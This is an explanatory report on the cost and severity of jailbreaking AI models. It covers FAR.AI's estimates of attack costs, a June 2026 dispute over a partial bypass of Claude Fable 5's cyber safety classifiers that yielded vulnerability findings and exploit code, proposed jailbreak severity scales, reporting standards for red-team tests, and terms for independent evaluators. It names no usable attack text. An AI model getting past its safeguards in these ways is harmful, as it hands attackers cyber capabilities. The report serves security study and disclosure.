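The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column estimates what an attacker would spend before confirming a first universal jailbreak, since an attacker needs only one. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because several versions of the same idea are not separate weaknesses. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries each combination on a few requests and runs a full test only if the result is promising. Without that quick check, the estimated cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

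Which domain appears weakest can even depend on the measure. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives Grok's lowest cost as $24, for cyber threats. But the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is $206 for cyber, the highest of the four domains where the search succeeded. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack that works in every domain. The technical report, however, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and it found none for Grok in biology.

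The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working ones is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker choosing at random would need to try more than 330 on average. The bound applies only to attackers who search the same collection in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, and an attacker using one might find a jailbreak for less, or find one outside the collection.

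Several other limits affect the dollar figures:

- They cover the price of using the models, but not the attacker's labour or the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit.
- The automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes in a sample checked by people, and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. The number of jailbreaks is therefore probably too low.
- The judge checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave the attacker a real capability gain.

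The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the estimated cost of breaking each one. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, the typical cost for Gemini ranged from under $300 to $3,300, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and the two models with no known jailbreak always ranked strongest.

The Minimal Standard that FAR.AI published with the leaderboard requires that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets usable help with these threats. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed, such as separate filters for requests and answers, so a model that fails lacks protection that was available. The standard is more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for certifying strong ones, because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

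An attack's cost also depends on whether people share it. One person might spend $14,200 to find a jailbreak and then publish it, so that everyone else can use it for almost nothing. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that people with little skill can reuse a single fixed attack for many requests. A company that runs its own model can try to block a published jailbreak, but nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. For those copies, an estimate should assume that the share of attackers able to use a known method will grow over time.

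Attackers can also choose between models. FAR.AI expects attackers refused by one model to try others, so a developer that makes its model harder to break may send some of them to a weaker one. The developer would be right to estimate less harm from its own product, but the total harm across all models might fall by much less.

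## Judging how serious a single finding is

An estimate of deployment risk covers many attackers and many attempts, but operators also have to judge single findings. When someone reports one way past a classifier, the operator has to decide, sometimes within hours, whether to leave it, patch it or take the product offline. In June 2026 a dispute broke out over such a finding about Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic. The two sides had read much the same report and reached opposite conclusions.

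### Three weeks in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
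| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because its users do defensive security work, while Fable 5 has safety classifiers that block dangerous requests for help with hacking. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who got fully past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

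Researchers at Amazon found a way to get partly past the classifiers. Fable 5 identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the controls the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

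### The administration's case

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, which raised national security fears. Fortune (2026) reports that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and that the officials dealing with Anthropic felt they had "proof".

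Another official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none passed the threshold Mythos had set. If that is right, a flaw in Fable's safeguards is worrying even when the first outputs it lets through are harmless, because of the abilities those safeguards restrict.

The rest of the administration's case concerns Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided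 the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official making a similar criticism.

### Anthropic's case

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and had not explained the national security concern in its letter. A company source told Axios that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down.

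In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, Amodei asks for more time and information and does not commit to withdrawing the model. Both sides' accounts therefore seem to agree that Anthropic did not pull Fable 5 when officials urged it to. They disagree about whether the company had seen enough evidence to justify doing so.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether weaker models could do the same things:

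| What Fable 5 did | Weaker models that could also do it |
|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities in the report | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote the code exploiting one of them | Every model that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents and that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way.

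According to Anthropic, government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That conclusion is about the safeguards as a whole and does not establish how serious Amazon's finding was.

Anthropic also objected to the precedent. Every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a rule that one such weakness justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. That is a good argument against the general rule, but not against the officials who thought this particular model was more dangerous than the others.

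### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's argument relies on a distinction between kinds of jailbreak. It sets the thresholds of its safety classifiers low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of extra blocking the safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin larger than in any earlier release. A jailbreak can then get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous:

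| Jailbreak | What it unblocks | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate severity |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most serious kind |

Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the first row, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June.

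The boundaries between the rows are not standard. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few. Breadth is only one part of severity, because a universal jailbreak could produce only information that a search engine would also provide, while a non-universal one could reveal an unknown flaw in software that half the world's companies use.

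Readers can also easily read too much into the absence of a known universal jailbreak. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July and found none, but that search took place after Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

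### What weaker models can prove

How serious a finding is depends mainly on how much it lets attackers do that existing tools don't. Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little or nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them.

Take an invented example in which a team tests a jailbreak on ten easy flaws and ten hard ones:

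| | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker public model, no jailbreak | 10 | 1 |
| Strong model, if the jailbreak is minor | 10 | 1 |
| Strong model, if the jailbreak is serious | 10 | 7 |

A report containing only easy flaws doesn't show whether the technique would also work on flaws that only the strong model can find. To find out, someone has to test it on those flaws. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they establish only a lower bound on what the technique could do.

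Whether a weaker model "could do the same" also depends on how many tries it gets. A weak model that finds a given flaw in 2% of runs has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 100 independent runs. A jailbroken model that finds it on the first run still helps the attacker, especially if the weak model's other answers, about 98 of them, are wrong but plausible enough that an expert has to sort through them. Anthropic does not say how many runs each model needed.

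A safeguard can fail without giving attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's list of blocked activities, published in early July, includes developing exploits, and Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That seems close enough to a blocked activity to reasonably call it a safeguard failure, even though Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic officials told the administration that the finding revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. That claim is harder to defend than their other one, that attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

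The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. The government may have known more than it published, since neither the NSA's review nor the other companies' reports are public. The evidence does not show how much the technique could have achieved against harder targets.

### The patch and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the small remainder, it expects any information that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. (*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's announcement doesn't claim this.)

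The figure applies to the technique in the report. Only a new attack designed for the patched version could show whether a variation of that technique still works, as with the malware classifier in the Cylance case.

The drawback is more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledges without giving a rate. On a service that handled 10 million harmless coding requests a day, each additional tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would block another 10,000 requests a day. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered the classifier while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

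When Fable's classifier blocks a request, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the patch did little to keep these flaws from attackers, and its main benefit would be against harder flaws that the technique might have found. If the comparison is wrong, both the patch and the original finding matter more. In either case, the users the patch inconveniences are mostly programmers.

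### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft in early July, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores a finding on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | Existing tools can already do it |
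| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level: none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Among the examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a tutorial-style example of a common database attack gets CJS-0.

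If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, the sum determines the level, which assessors may use their judgement to raise but may not lower. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, for instance, or because no fix is possible soon.

Adding scores makes some sense if each point multiplies risk by a fixed amount. If every point triples the risk, a finding with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 1 has a risk of 3⁶, or 729, on an arbitrary scale, and so does a finding with scores of 4, 0, 1 and 1. Adding points is then the same as multiplying risks, as the formula for expected harm does. The zero rule also fits, since a product with one factor of zero is zero.

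Nobody has measured whether a point of breadth adds as much risk as a point of capability gain. The first finding helps attackers a little with many tasks, while the second gives expert-level help with one software flaw. An electricity company running the flawed software might not consider the two findings equally serious.

In June, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. On Anthropic's own scale, simplicity makes a finding more serious because it raises the scores for ease and discoverability. The argument is reassuring only if the capability gain is zero, because simplicity then doesn't affect the rating. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0. The administration would have scored the gain above zero, so the simplicity would have counted against Anthropic.

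### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical model that has been jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would help them little.

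| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find it | None | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| Jailbreak severity | Well above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

CJS grades what a jailbreak adds, whereas the software industry's usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), grades flaws from 0 to 10. Oracle lists Log4Shell with a CVSS base score of 10.0. The base score describes what an attacker can do to a server that still has the flaw, so it doesn't fall once scanners can detect the flaw.

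A CJS level needs a date because it can change between assessments. The rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so the level can be lower in a later one if other tools have improved. It can also be higher, for example if someone posts a confidential technique online and its discoverability score jumps.

### Other scales

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline: universality, depth (whether the jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agentic task), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method). Three of these resemble Anthropic's axes. The fourth, depth, is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less help to someone using the model as an agent.

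0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system that counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, while Anthropic's breadth axis counts tasks and targets. The difference matters when a technique works on ten companies' models and only one company fixes it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS and names three measures: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that an industry association is now proposing the scale, rather than one developer and its partners. The three measures don't include discoverability, so unless ease of deployment covers it, a finding's rating would stay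 the same after someone published the technique.

None of these axes describes the product the model runs in. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has had this problem for two decades. According to the newsletter, one study found that prioritizing fixes by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and US federal agencies have now replaced it as the basis for repair deadlines. A severity level can help a developer decide which report to read first, but a company that uses the model still has to consider what the model can access in its own product.

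### Developers grading their own products

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's draft is that developers assign the scores for their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given detailed help towards a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

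Anthropic's older bounty programme shows how much discretion a developer can keep. It pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, which Anthropic judges with an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion". Its newer programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, is more open but doesn't pay finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

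A public scale with a floor makes understatement harder, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft. The floor prevents a developer from lowering a level, but the developer can still give low scores at the start. A single zero for capability gain is enough to produce CJS-0, so the capability gain score deserves the closest outside scrutiny.

Other graders also have interests. Whoever reports a flaw may want a bounty or publicity. Amazon sells cloud services to governments but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives in June are hard to guess. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported attack, try it on other developers' models and assess its severity. Government testers are less likely to protect a company's reputation, but this administration was already in a long-running conflict with Anthropic over the use of its models, and the Pentagon had blacklisted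 the company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and coordinate fixes, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Resilient Cyber's writer, who helped found OWASP's scoring system for AI flaws, would prefer to move the scale itself to an existing security organisation such as OWASP.

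An appeal seems the most practical of these for now, because it needs no new institution. It would work best if the developer had to give the expert the comparison behind the capability score: the tasks, the models and the number of runs.

### Choosing what to compare with

Even an honest grader has to choose which existing tools to count. In this invented case, an attacker with the jailbroken model needs 8 hours to build a working attack:

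| Compared with | Hours needed without the jailbreak | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security tools | 40 | 32 |
| A public AI model with its safeguards on | 10 | 2 |
| A rival's model that someone has already jailbroken | 8 | 0 |

The same finding could be serious, minor or CJS-0, depending on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and the Fable 5 dispute suggests it still is. The choice is harder than in a research paper, because the right baseline depends on what attackers have as well as on running both methods under equal conditions.

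The last row, which counts a rival's jailbroken model, is the most contentious. Attackers can use such a model, so counting it gives a realistic estimate of how much harm the finding adds. But it also means that the developer with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for everyone, and each company can excuse its own failures by pointing to the others. The middle row is a fairer test of a safeguard, and Anthropic used it in its 12 June statement when it said that other models found the flaws without a bypass.

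The baseline also rises with every release, including the developer's own. Opus 4.8 is an Anthropic model, and its abilities now count among the "existing tools" that reduce the severity of findings about Fable 5. Over several years, every jailbreak could score close to zero when reported, while the total help available to attackers grew enormously. A severity scale for single findings can't measure this growth, so developers would also need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021.

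### Small findings that combine

A grade for one finding can also be too low if the finding is useful only together with others. Suppose that an attack has three steps and that an attacker has a 10% chance of managing each one alone. The chance of completing all three, if the steps are independent, is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Three separate jailbreaks each raise one step to 90%:

| Jailbreaks available | Chance of completing the attack |
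|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Any one | 0.9% |
| Any two | 8.1% |
| All three | 72.9% |

Each jailbreak alone adds 0.8 percentage points, so an assessor who added up the individual results would expect an increase of 2.4 points, but the jailbreaks together add 72.8 points.

Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that links with other open findings. This only works if someone keeps a list of open findings and compares new reports with it. Read literally, the zero rule ends the scoring before anyone considers combinations, so a technique that gives no gain alone could drop off the list at CJS-0 even if it supplies a missing step for another technique. Developers could avoid this by keeping informational findings on file and rechecking them whenever a related report arrives.

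Different people may also hold findings that need to be judged together. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, from Amazon. CNAS describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. If those were separate techniques, a grade for Amazon's alone would have been incomplete, and only someone with all the reports could have worked out the combined risk. Confidentiality agreements that stop finders from telling other developers or the government make the combined risk harder to assess.

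Closing any one of the three holes cuts the attacker's chance of success from 72.9% to 8.1%, so a developer short of time can start with the one that is easiest to fix or whose fix would cause the fewest false alarms.

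## Writing or auditing the report

The Fable 5 dispute is hard to judge from outside because nobody published some basic facts, such as how many runs the weaker models needed to find the same flaws. A red team can avoid this by reporting a fairly short list of facts, and an auditor can use the same list to find what a report leaves out.

### What to state

| Item | What the report should give | Wrong conclusion that a gap allows |
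|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test and the result that would refute it, written before the test | A test of small pixel changes shows what ordinary sellers will do |
| Version and date | The model, threshold and test dates behind each figure | Results from two versions describe one system |
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can change | A classifier that fails under full access also fails against sellers without it |
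| Attack and effort | All settings, queries and working hours, and what the team tried without success | A weak attack's failure means that the classifier is strong |
| Baselines | Who ran each one, on what, and with how much computing and tuning | A difference between two test set-ups is progress |
| Success criterion | The exact rule, who or what applied it, and how often they were wrong | Malware that no longer runs counts as an evasion |
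| Denominators | Raw counts at every step, and the number of tries per target | The best of many tries is the rate for one try |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the number of independent targets | A lucky sample is a real difference |
| False positives | The share of harmless inputs flagged at the same threshold | A classifier that blocks nearly everything is excellent |
| Untested layers | Every stage of the live system that the test left out | The whole system failed, or the missing stages would have saved it |
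| Fixes and retests | What changed, and how a new attack did against the changed version | Blocking the old examples removes the weakness |

An auditor with little time should start with the raw counts, because most other figures follow from them. A success rate of 94.7% could mean 900 of 950 images, with a 95% interval of 93.3% to 96.2%, or 18 of 19, with an interval of 74% to 99.9% by an exact method. Counts also make mistakes easier to find. If a team attacks 25 targets and scores each as a success or a failure, its success rate must be a multiple of 4%, so a reported 94.7% is either an error or based on a different denominator.

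Versions of a system are easy to mix up, even in careful work. For example, the two main results of the 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers came from different versions, but a hurried reader could credit both to one.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of nearly identical ones. They also want teams to release their code and the exact model they tested, partly because this saves others work. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the defences from a single conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A simple script that runs the complete defence on one input also helps, since developers tend to write code that processes thousands of inputs quickly, which is harder for an outsider to check.

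Baselines can go out of date between the test and the report. If a defence's developers reported 99% accuracy and someone later reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say comparisons should use 80%, because the original figure was wrong.

### What existing standards cover

Four existing documents cover parts of this list. Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for researchers who propose defences. Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy to give the field a common language and to inform later standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with input from 23 experts, proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. The fourth, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, is the only one with legal force.

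| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of Carlini and colleagues | Threat model, adaptive attacks, all settings, accuracy without an attack, code and models | Confidence intervals, other layers of a live system, retests after a fix |
| NIST's taxonomy | Shared terms for attacks and for attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities | Any list of what a test report must contain |
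| STREAM | Model version, active safeguards, grading, number of runs, uncertainty, baselines | False positives on harmless requests, retests after a fix |
| Article 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with accuracy figures in the instructions for use | How strong an attack the system must withstand, and how to count successes |

The checklist describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test, and its first instruction is to keep thinking instead of following it mindlessly. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the model of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest known in 2019, did not satisfy them all. An auditor who finds an item missing should therefore ask the team why, since there may be a good reason.

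STREAM has useful items that the checklist lacks. It asks which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It also asks how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. The marketplace could adopt the first item by deciding before the test that it will change its image checks if more than 10% of altered photographs get past both. Without such a rule, managers who see a 40% pass rate may find reasons to accept it.

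However, STREAM's first version covers standard question sets, not red-teaming, so a team has to adapt it. It also grades the quality of the reporting rather than the test, so a clear description of a weak attack could get full marks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but probably not to a classifier for banned goods. Developers of high-risk systems must take suitable measures against adversarial inputs, but the article sets no minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, and a system that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. An amendment moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital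 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a company that wants a thorough report mostly has to ask for it in its own contracts.

### Gaps in developers' own accounts

Developers of language models publish system cards, which describe the safety tests of a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not yet exist at the time. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's card for its o3 model, which included a published test on laboratory protocols that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless the developer documents such changes well.

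McCaslin and colleagues also warn about cards that give results only for a model with its safeguards on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak. To judge a safety classifier, a reader needs results for the model with and without it. Outside testers can run both kinds of test too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing for cyber and biological risks used models with and without safety measures.

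Companies' statements about particular classifiers have had similar gaps. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for Fable 5's new safety classifier, and BlackBerry gave no success rate for Cylance's other defences. Either figure might have counted against the company. Its absence doesn't prove that anyone was hiding something, because the company may never have measured it, but a reader should not assume that the figure was good.

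### How much to publish

Details that let other researchers repeat an attack also let attackers use it. Releasing code and models, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, is a good rule for research defences that nobody relies on yet. But if the marketplace released its classifier, every seller would have white-box access to it. The marketplace can publish the counts, the limits on changes and the general type of attack, and withhold the model, the attack code and the altered photographs.

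The finder can release more by doing it in stages, telling the developer first and publishing after a fix. OpenAI asks people who report a flaw in its systems not to share the details while it works on a fix, and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. When OpenAI finds flaws in other organisations' software, it does not commit to strict publication dates, but may publish with the vendor's permission or in certain other circumstances. Flexible timing protects users during a difficult repair, but it also reduces some of the pressure on the developer, and a finding could stay private for years if the repair never comes. The two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a date after which the finder may publish at least the existence and severity of the flaw.

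Private replication gives readers some assurance before the vulnerability is fixed. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's cooperation with two such institutes, one American and one British.

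The statement should give a result, not just approval. Suppose an outside laboratory reruns the marketplace's gradient attack on 100 randomly chosen images from the original 950 and evades the classifier on 93, which is consistent with the team's 94.7%. "We reviewed the methodology and found it sound" would give a reader much less evidence, because a reviewer can approve a method without noticing that the code doesn't follow it.

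### What outside assessors may publish

An outside assessor can choose what to test, as well as replicate existing results. The contract strongly affects how useful this is to the public. In 2025, OpenAI required its assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and its standard terms treated even the contract's conditions as confidential.

The terms for outside evaluators changed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.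 A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
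| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Four months within an agreed scope |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may reveal about them | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
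| A further limit | Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

These terms clearly improve on the 2025 ones, mainly because assessors can now tell readers what is missing. Transluce will also list the access it requested and say whether OpenAI agreed, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

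A developer with the right to redact can still remove most of the evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

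A count of redactions means little unless the reader also knows how much the assessor saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although its terms were stricter than those of later assessments and let Anthropic veto the whole review. It relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written, while the later assessors had much deeper access and so more secrets to protect.

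Access can also be in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cites outside researchers who feared that the limits could prevent a definite finding. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but they might not have heard of the problem at all if Apollo had no right to explain its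 working conditions publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the agreement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies make few structured claims that anyone could verify or refute. She thinks assessors have a valuable role, but that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her subject is the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. A classifier test is easier to audit because the team can state an exact claim and count the evasions. Her objection still applies to a classifier report that offers an assessor's general approval instead of those counts.

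If the marketplace hires an assessor, it could reasonably ask the assessor to redact attack code and customers' data. The assessor should be free to publish everything else without approval, including a list of what the marketplace withheld.

### A completed entry for the marketplace

The entry below brings together the marketplace's invented results and adds a repair. It fits on about a page.

| Item | Entry |
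|---|---|
| Claims, written 1 October 2026 | (A) No change of up to 8 steps per pixel hides a banned item that the classifier now catches. One evasion refutes this. (B) At most 10% of altered photographs that fool our copy of the classifier also pass both image checks on the live site. |
| System | Copy: classifier 4.1. Live site: photo compression, classifier 4.2 and second check 2.0, at their normal thresholds. Tests ran from 5 to 23 October 2026. |
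| Threat model | A seller who wants banned goods to pass, has full access to the copy and may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. |
| Images | 1,000 photographs of 1,000 different banned items, chosen at random from those that a manual audit found. |
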